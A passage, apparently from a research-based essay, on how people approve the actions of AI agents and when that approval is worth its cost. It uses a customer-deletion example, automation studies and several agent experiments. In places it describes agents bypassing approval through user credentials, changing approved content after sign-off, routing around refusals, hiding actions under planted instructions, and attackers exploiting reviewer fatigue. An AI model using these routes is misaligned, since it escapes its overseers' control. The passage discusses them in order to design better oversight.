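Once the employee has accepted the plan, the agent turns it into tool calls, and the harness can hold each call until the employee approves it. In the duplicates run, this is the first point at which anyone could see that the delete command lacks its date filter, and the last point at which the command can be stopped before it deletes anything. Long before AI agents existed, aviation researchers studied how well people use such chances to catch errors.

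### When the machine does more than expected

In Olson and Sarter's consent experiment, each of the eight descents contained a different conflict. Air traffic controllers sent the pilots clearances (instructions such as an altitude to descend to), and the pilots had to step in if the aircraft's automation was about to do something wrong.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is a problem, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unexpected way.

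The 30 pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame the combination of pilots having trouble predicting what the automation would do and displays giving them poor feedback about it.

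In an example from *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to keep to those limits. But pilots in highly automated cockpits mostly check particular readings to confirm what they already expect. They look for the new runway, find it and move on, and nothing draws their attention to the missing limits.

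This way of checking works better when a machine does too little, because what the pilot looks for is then missing. Even looking in the right place may not be enough. In Olson's simulator research, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error among many similar-looking numbers.

Olson's thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which seems to cover the same experiment, also links missed conflicts to high trust in controllers and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. So telling reviewers to be suspicious may not help much if they don't know where to look.

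The delete command without its date filter is the kind of conflict the pilots missed most. It removes the 1,200 records the employee expects to lose and 1,900 others. An employee who checks whether the command covers the March duplicates will find that it does. People can't be relied on to look for effects they don't expect, so the approval request has to point out those effects.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

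Anthropic ran a much larger test with a coding agent and reported it in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.)

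The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Letting either the tester or the check stop a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers did worst on the 116 commands that the check let through, where a second opinion was most needed, and refused only 5% of them.

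People also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also explains only part of the problem, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

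Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The permissions people give in advance are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share with rules for interpreters such as Python at 43%, and a Python script can do almost anything, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

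*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let actions run without an approval prompt, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. Some cases involved both problems. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

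Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

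### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change to it. Commands that a company considers clearly dangerous are also likely to be the kind its own check blocks. This is a reason to doubt the 89% figure more than the 13.6% figure, which doesn't depend on how good the check is.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They also lacked what may be a reviewer's main advantage over a machine, knowing what they wanted the agent to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company's engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up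 the PR", and would probably have known that this didn't mean overwriting the project's history.

Some of those 52 cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some real mistakes. The sample is also small, so about nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Manual mode would then have about six flagged sessions with serious harm (100 × 0.063) and auto mode about seven (300 × 0.024), so auto mode would look slightly worse. Standing permissions may also have let some commands in the manual sessions run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores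 the broadest of those permissions, so part of the gap could come from manual mode commands that nobody reviewed.

The 89% also means little without a rate of false blocks. The tester study doesn't include one, but Anthropic's engineers measured it separately for the earlier version, which worked in two stages. A quick first stage leaned towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged.

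| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unwanted actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a run of 100 harmless calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ .33). That is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue, but it would be more of a nuisance if every false block meant calling a person.

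Some evidence for automated checks comes from outside the company. Hossain and colleagues let a monitor block agents' requests without human approval. For one agent, the number of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless runs that finished fell only from 104 to 100. The agents used small models and the researchers wrote the attacks, so these rates won't carry over directly either. But they also suggest that software can screen many actions while disrupting little ordinary work.

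A check, like a person, can still miss errors if it doesn't see the information that would reveal them. Anthropic's earlier version read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. In the duplicates run, such a check might notice that the delete command has no date filter even though the employee asked only about the March import. It could not notice the Kellers, whose names appear only in the results, and neither could a person who saw only the command.

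### Every action or only some

If people tire of approval prompts, an agent could ask them only about actions that are irreversible, costly or visible to outsiders. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar approach with 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

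One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the group for approval, including all seven that had not been requested. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Unrequested actions stopped |
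|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

Cutting the number of approval prompts almost in half saved a little time but didn't make people refuse more. People with fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, though their prompts no longer included the easiest decisions.

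Setting rules in advance worked worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention. This group's result is a little less certain because Yan recruited some extra participants directly into it.

Frequent prompts may still tire reviewers, and this study was hardly long enough to show it. Participants spent about two minutes reviewing in the whole session, whereas people using a coding agent may see hundreds of prompts. The 59.6% is also far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, probably because the approval requests were in plain language and more than a third were for actions the user hadn't asked for. Unrequested actions aren't always harmful. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 agreed to a phone call to the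 airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

The argument for asking for approval less often is therefore that it helps in long sessions and leaves more time for the remaining requests. Asking less often doesn't make a badly written request easier to judge.

Current practice is moving in this direction. In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can read and search freely. It can edit files inside the project because version control (a record of every change) makes those edits easy to review. Most other actions go to the automated check, which by default blocks things like mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending internal data to outside services. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for subscribers in most of its Claude apps, but it still recommends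 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, found a similar pattern in a public catalogue of 50 agent loops, which are reusable instructions that set when an agent starts, what it should achieve, how it checks its work and when it stops. Of these loops, 36% include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, affect production systems, involve money or reach the outside world. One person classified the loops and they all come from one catalogue, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

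Practitioners say they already divide their attention in this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

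Deciding which actions should require approval is difficult. Merging adds an agent's changes to the main version of a program, and a company can usually reverse it, but not before other people have built on the changes or customers have started using them. A payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates, and a deletion if there is a backup, but a sent email isn't. A reviewer may not be able to tell from a command's name whether its effects can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

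Software also makes mistakes when it sorts actions into categories. Yan had a language model classify 120 tools from their descriptions, then simulated a rule forbidding each type of action. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When the model passed its uncertain cases to a person, the share missed fell to 11%, but the share wrongly blocked rose to 7%. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult to classify, but a company would still be unwise to let such a classifier decide alone which tools can reach its customer database. The employee can instead list the few operations that always need approval there, starting with deleting records and sending emails.

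### What the request should show

A reviewer who sees the SQL command has to work out what it will do. A better request for the command without its date filter would look something like this:

> Delete 3,100 customer records from the live database. You asked to remove duplicates from the 1 March import, but 1,900 of these records are older. There is no backup, so this can't be undone.

The second sentence draws attention to an effect the employee doesn't expect, which the pilots' displays failed to do. The third covers whether the action can be reversed, which Salerno and colleagues recommend showing because people already consider it when they decide. Neither sentence protects Marta Keller, so the request should also include a few of the most doubtful pairs.

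The facts shown to the approver should come from the harness, not the agent. For example, the harness can get the number of records from a trial run and the date of the last backup from the database. If the agent writes the description, it will describe its own mistakes as correct, and it may hide what it is doing if it is following planted instructions. For much the same reason, Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from what its automated check reads, so that they couldn't lead the check to a bad decision. When the engineers put explanations and tool results back in, the check got worse at catching unwanted actions.

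In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 33 seconds to decide when shown an action's consequence, compared with 39 seconds when shown the full log. They also answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly, 82% compared with 77%. But 33 seconds is still about twice as long as they took with a short description. That delay is acceptable for three or four important actions, but not for a hundred routine ones.

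The consequence display didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file came to contain forbidden data. A summary can also be wrong, and a confident wrong summary encourages the automation bias it is supposed to prevent. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing.

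### Approving exactly what will happen

Even a good approval request doesn't help if the action that runs differs from the one the employee approved. In the duplicates run, the delete command reads which customers to delete from the working table of suspected duplicates. If the agent adds 50 names to that table after the employee approves the command, the same command deletes up to 50 more customers. A harness that checks only whether the command's text has changed would allow this.

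*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. The system computes a fingerprint of the approved content and stores it with the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the approval rules in force. Changing even one character of the content would change the fingerprint. Just before the action runs, a separate program checks it against this record. If the content has changed, the approval no longer counts and the request goes back to a person.

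For the deletion, the fingerprint would have to cover the 1,200 customer numbers as well as the command. The harness should also recheck anything the decision depended on, such as the backup. If an employee approved the deletion because a backup existed, that approval does not cover deleting without one.

The separate program must also be the only one with the password or key needed for the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents can often access the user's credentials when they run commands, so an agent could bypass the approval step. In the duplicates run, the agent's database account should be able to read customer records but not delete them. The program that checks approvals would have its own account for deletions.

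This design ensures that the action the agent runs is the one the reviewer approved, but it can't ensure that the reviewer decided well. The researchers have tested it only on made-up workflows and past records, not with people approving live actions.

Those records do cast doubt on reusing old approvals, as a "don't ask again" button does. The researchers looked for requests that exactly matched an earlier one. Among 33,056 code changes, reusing the earlier decision would have saved less than 1% of reviews. Among 236,532 machine-translated passages, it would have saved 17%, but in about a third of those cases the reviewer's second decision differed from the earlier one. People may change their minds even about identical text, so one approval is weak evidence of what they will want next time. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than a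 preference.

Refusals need a clear scope too. One of their interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals or found a way around them. Users often want an agent to look for another route, but if the employee refuses to delete the older customers, the agent shouldn't mark them all as inactive instead. A second button would let users rule out the result by any method, not just the one proposed.

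### Approving the finished result before release

An agent can often do all its work where it can't cause harm and leave the consequential action until the end. The person who approves that action is then approving the finished result. This is already common in programming, where an agent changes a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes that shows every changed line. Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and the robotics company Nuro whose agents run in auto mode and hand engineers finished pull requests to review. The reviewer makes one decision instead of answering dozens of prompts, and can look at what the agent produced without predicting it from a command.

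In the duplicates run, the employee would check the cleaned copy of the customer table and the draft emails. The total would reveal a missing date filter, and the Kellers would appear near the top of the removed records if these were sorted with the most doubtful first.

But the shop keeps running during the review. If a customer changes address in that time, replacing the live table with the cleaned copy would restore the old address. It is safer to apply only the approved deletions to the live table, and to have the software check each of those records first and return it to the employee if it has changed since the copy was made.

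A finished result can also be too large or too polished for people to examine properly. About half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check the result once the agent has finished. But one interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, planned to read nothing and only test whether it worked. Salerno and colleagues also cite research in which pull requests written with AI went through faster and received fewer comments than those written by people alone. Reviewers may have looked less closely, or the changes may have been simpler.

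Late review suits code and database changes because software can list every change. It works less well for a long report, where a wrong assumption on the first page may affect everything after it and force the agent to start again. Late review also cannot prevent harm that occurs while the agent is working, such as when it sends confidential records to its provider.

The employee can release the actions in stages, approving the deletions first, keeping the backup, and holding the emails for a day or two. If a customer whose record was deleted tries to log in and complains, the company can restore the record before it has told anyone that their duplicate account is gone.

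## Calculating which approval points are worth their cost

An approval point prevents some losses and takes some of a reviewer's time, and a company can compare the two in money. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It needs the chance of a failure, how often each would miss one or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of the resulting decisions. The same reasoning gives a formula for an approval point:

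net value per run = p × v × d × L − t − w

- p is the chance that a run contains a harmful error.
- v is the share of those errors that a reviewer could see at this point.
- d is the detection rate for the errors that are visible.
- L is the loss averted by catching one.
- t is the cost of the reviewer's time.
- w is the cost of sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

The first four terms multiply, so a very careful reviewer still prevents nothing if the request hides the Kellers.

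### The duplicates run in dollars

Suppose the mail-order company often lets agents change its customer database. Most of the figures below are invented, and the measured ones come from other settings.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a harmful error | 1 in 200 | Invented |
| Loss from one such error | $20,000 | Invented |
| Reviewer's time | $1 a minute | Invented |
| Answering one prompt | 15 seconds ($0.25) | Close to the 16 seconds volunteers took with a short description |
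| Reviewing a plan | 4.5 minutes ($4.50) | Guess |
| Errors visible in the prompts | 100% | Generous guess |
| Errors visible in the plan | 40% | Guess with some support |
| Detection rate with sixty prompts | 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, whole sessions |
| Detection rate with three prompts | 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session |
| Detection rate for plans | 50% | Guess |
| Cost of wrong refusals | $0 | Left out at first |

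Without approval, harmful errors cost the company an average of $100 a run ($20,000 / 200). The employee could answer a prompt for each of sixty tool calls, or only for the three that can't be undone, such as the deletion and the emails. The employee could also review only the plan, or review the plan and then answer those three prompts.

| Arrangement | Loss prevented | Review time | Net value per run | Break-even detection rate |
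|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty prompts | $13.60 | $15.00 | −$1.40 | 15% |
| Three prompts | $17.00 | $0.75 | $16.25 | 0.75% |
| Plan review | $20.00 | $4.50 | $15.50 | 11.25% |
| Plan review, then three prompts | $33.60 | $5.25 | $28.35 | 0.9% for the prompts |

In the last row, plan review prevents $20 of the expected loss, and the prompts then prevent 17% of the remaining $80, which is $13.60. The break-even rate is the review cost divided by the loss a perfect reviewer would prevent. For plan review, that is $4.50 / $40.

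Sixty prompts are $17.65 worse than three. Only $3.40 of that comes from the lower detection rate, and the other $14.25 is the employee's time. So even if the employee stayed as alert as at the start, sixty prompts would gain only $2 a run.

### Why detection falls as requests multiply

More approval requests give the reviewer more work and make harmful ones a smaller share of the total. If one run in 200 contains a harmful error, one request in 12,000 is harmful when each run has sixty requests, compared with one in 600 when each run has three.

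When people search images for a target in experiments, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% just because the target appears less often. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, with no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from everything else. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may likewise need to see a much more obvious problem before refusing one.

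The effect may be larger in the laboratory than at work. It was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of agents seldom find out, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the misses. In its experiment, 60 people looked for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and the paper attributes most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

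Something similar happens with office work. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 simulated emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. This is a problem for a company that screens requests automatically before people review them, because a better screen makes harmful requests rarer among those that reach a person.

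It also makes the 13.6% and 17% in the example look optimistic. Every session in Anthropic's study contained a dangerous command, but only one run in 200 does here. The three prompts would still break even at a detection rate of 0.75%.

Some evidence about the effect of workload comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million automatic reminders, for example about vaccines that were due. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But seeing more patients made no difference, and their response to new reminders didn't decline over the following months.

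The number of requests per case seems to matter more than the daily total, which is mildly reassuring for an employee who supervises twenty runs a day with three prompts each. But the study only compared clinicians with one another, and ignoring a reminder can be the right decision.

If reviewers become less reliable as requests add up, asking them to approve every action can let more dangerous actions through than asking about only the riskiest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 proposed agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, after which reliability fell by two percentage points per request to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through,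 even though some were never reviewed.

The simulation involved no people, and as Turan acknowledges, its result follows from the fatigue it assumes. Real reviewers, unlike the simulated one, also make mistakes from the start. But the simulation does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approved 40% of malicious actions that came after 50 harmless ones, compared with none when the guard sent only 26%.

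### How the ranking changes with the assumptions

The expected loss matters most, and the company will probably know it least well.

| Expected loss per run | Sixty prompts | Three prompts | Plan review | Plan review, then three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$13.64 | $0.95 | −$2.50 | −$1.89 |
| $100 | −$1.40 | $16.25 | $15.50 | $28.35 |
| $500 | $53.00 | $84.25 | $95.50 | $162.75 |

If harmful errors are expected to cost less than about $4.40 a run, none of the four arrangements is worth its cost. Between $4.40 and about $27, the three prompts alone are the best choice, and above $27 it is worth adding plan review. If each harmful error costs $20,000, the $27 threshold corresponds to one such error in about 740 runs.

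Plan review and the three prompts are only 75 cents apart, so their order means little. Plan review would rank higher if it caught 52% of visible errors instead of 50%. The calculation also favors the prompts by assuming that every error is visible in them, which isn't true in the Kellers' case. If only half of harmful errors are visible in the prompts, their value falls to $7.75, and plan review is clearly the better single approval point.

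*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the 40%. It traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 of them (39%), the fault entered while the system was setting up the task or planning. A language model did the tracing, and no human has checked a sample. Ten of the 37 faults were garbled instructions passed from one agent to others, which a written plan might not reveal. Without those ten, the share is 28% and plan review is worth $9.50.

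Nobody has measured how often people catch harmful errors in plans. If the rate were 17%, the same as for single commands, plan review would gain only $2.30 alone and $1.14 when added to the three prompts. Plan review would also not be worth adding if it took the 18 minutes that developers spent with Waypoint, because plan review and the three prompts together would gain $14.85, less than the prompts gain alone.

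The combined figure of $28.35 is correct only if the prompts are as likely to catch an error the plan review missed as any other error, but the missed errors may be harder to notice. If the prompts caught only 5% of them, the combination would gain $18.75, which is still more than either part alone.

Wrong refusals add to the net loss from the sixty prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which would be 1.8 in a run of sixty, and nearly all of those refusals would block harmless commands. If each costs a dollar, the net loss grows from $1.40 to $3.20. Users reject 39% of plans, but even if all the rejected plans were sound, each rejection would have to cost about $40 to cancel out the $15.50 gain.

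A bigger worry is that a reviewer may turn a good plan into a harmful one. The formula omits this risk, though editing made good plans worse in the experiment by He and colleagues. If each harmful error costs $20,000, one extra error in about 1,300 runs would cancel the gain from plan review. Letting employees reject a plan with a comment may therefore be safer than letting them delete steps themselves.

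An automated check changes the calculation more than any of this. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and people refused only six of the 116 that it let through. At those rates, the check would prevent $89 of the $100 expected loss, and three human prompts after it would prevent another 57 cents at a cost of 75 cents. The prompts would be worth their cost again if the expected loss exceeded about $132. But these figures apply to commands that are recognizably dangerous from their text, and an employee who sees the Kellers' records can still prevent a loss that the check would miss.

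Improving the approval requests costs little in comparison. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took 33 seconds to decide when the display explained an action's consequences. With three prompts, the extra time would cost 90 cents a run, which a rise in the detection rate from 17% to 17.9% would cover.

### When the agent can redo the work

If the agent cleans a copy of the customer table, a mistake mostly means spending time to find it and redo the work. The employee then has to decide how often to check, a decision that Zhou and colleagues model in *When Should Users Check?*.

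The model follows observed user behavior. The user checks the latest result. If it is wrong, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, looks forward from there to find the first mistake, and tells the agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes everything from the mistake on. The model assumes that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, and that everything before a confirmed step is right. Given how reliable each step is and how long checking, diagnosing and redoing take, a program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimize the expected total time.

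Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

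The time saved depended heavily on where the mistake was. Tasks with an early mistake took about 29% less time, those with a mistake in the middle about 2% less, and those with a late one 4.5% more. In the runs Wang and colleagues traced, most faults came early, typically about a fifth of the way through, so the first check may be the most useful.

Two features of the experiment probably make the saving look larger than it would be in an office. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, and in a task without one, intermediate checks only add time. The person also spent 78% of the total time waiting while the agent worked. An employee who does something else in the meantime loses much less when the agent has to redo a few steps, but still has to stop for every check.

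A simple formula gives roughly the same schedule. Suppose the employee checks every k steps, each check costs c, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and redoing a step costs s. Checking then costs c/k per step. An interval of k steps contains a mistake with a probability of about kε, and on average the mistake is halfway through, so the agent has to redo k/2 steps. That costs kε × (k/2) × s per interval, or εsk/2 per step. The total cost per step is

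c/k + εsk/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/k² + εs/2, is zero:

k = √(2c/(εs))

If a check takes 30 seconds, 5% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes 20 seconds, the best interval between checks, k, is √60, or about eight steps. A rough estimate of the agent's error rate is good enough, because checking every four steps or every 16 takes only about a quarter more time, counting both checks and redone steps, than checking every eight. Checking every step takes nearly four times as much. If only 0.5% of steps go wrong, the interval grows to about 24 steps, and many tasks would need just one check at the end.

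Supercomputer engineers use the same square-root formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) derives the formula and shows that it holds when faults are rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval. With eight steps and a 5% error rate, two errors fall in the same interval about 6% of the time, roughly twice the paper's 3% limit. The formula still works fairly well here. With the same numbers, the full costs in Zhou and colleagues' model give a best interval of seven steps in a long task.

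The formula also assumes that all steps are equally risky and that the employee notices every mistake at the next check. If the employee has only a 50% chance of noticing a mistake at each check, the agent builds on it for an extra interval on average, and the best interval shrinks to between four and five steps. Checking more often could backfire, though, if it makes the employee less attentive.

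Redoing the work also has to be possible. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. They also cite earlier work in which agents could repeat payments after being restored to a previous state.

The formula gives the wrong answer for irreversible actions. Suppose one step sends an email, and a wrong email costs the company $20,000. The company loses that amount whether the next check comes one step later or ten. The loss adds the same constant to the total cost for every value of k, so it disappears from the derivative, and the result is still eight steps however much damage the email does. Only a check before sending can prevent the loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore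 mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems.

Deletions with a backup are reversible for a limited time. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) study errors that stay hidden for a while on computers that can keep only a few saved states. If an error is detected too late, every remaining save already contains it, and the calculation has to restart from the beginning.

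Suppose customers whose records are wrongly deleted take 30 days on average to complain, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, a common engineering assumption. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, about 37% (e⁻¹) of the complaints will come too late to restore the records. If it keeps them for 90 days, about 5% (e⁻³) will. Keeping backups longer may therefore prevent more harm than adding another approval prompt, and it doesn't take up anyone's attention.

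## Preparing and testing the people who approve

A backup kept for 90 days helps only if someone at the mail-order company can use it. Suppose the employee has approved the list, the plan and the delete command, and Marta Keller then complains that she can't log in. The employee has to recognize that the agent caused this, trace the mistake to the matching rule, and stop any other run that uses it. They then have to restore the relatives' deleted records without overwriting newer orders, and finish removing the real duplicates. Clicking "Approve" all year gives them almost no practice at these tasks.

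### How people lose the skills that recovery needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. But people who only watch get little practice, so even experienced operators may have lost their skill by the time they have to take over.

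Bainbridge's argument covers knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The mail-order company could have the same problem once the employees who used to clean the customer table themselves have left. A better agent may make this worse, because people who step in less often need more training to do it well.

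Experiments have found less skill loss than we might expect from this argument. The Berlin students, for example, showed little sign of it after two hours with an aid. But Manzey and colleagues point out that skill loss usually develops over months and years at work, so a laboratory session may underestimate it.

### Whether approving agents wears reviewers down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extends it. The paper claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents damages the abilities needed to supervise them.

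Their evidence comes from other people's studies, and much of it is about using AI in general, not approving what agents do. They cite research that links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. They also cite software developers' own accounts of struggling to pay attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But connectivity was measured while people were using the model, and they may think less about an essay when a machine helps write it without losing the ability to write one themselves.

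A stronger test would measure how well the same reviewers catch agents' errors before and after months of approving their work. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities decline in real deployments. For now, their claim is a plausible extrapolation. Anthropic's testers did detect less late in their sessions, but that may reflect tiredness, which can pass overnight, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

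They also hypothesize a feedback loop but don't measure it. Developers often train models on signals of user approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing summaries that discourage checking.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while keeping track of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

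Many of Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations would make sense even if the claim about lasting damage turned out to be wrong. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The person who approves an output shouldn't be someone who benefits from its approval. They also suggest that companies plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as a reason for a break or retraining. They haven't tested this set of measures, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

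At the mail-order company, the employee could clean a small batch of duplicates by hand every month. This would help them keep some of the skill, and they might also find a family whose records the agent's rule would have merged.

### Letting people see the machine fail

The best-tested way to prepare reviewers is to let them experience a failure. In a 2008 experiment from the Berlin laboratory, people whose training included rare failures of a diagnostic aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

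Their own experiment with 88 students gives clearer evidence. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then got either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed this later wrong diagnosis.

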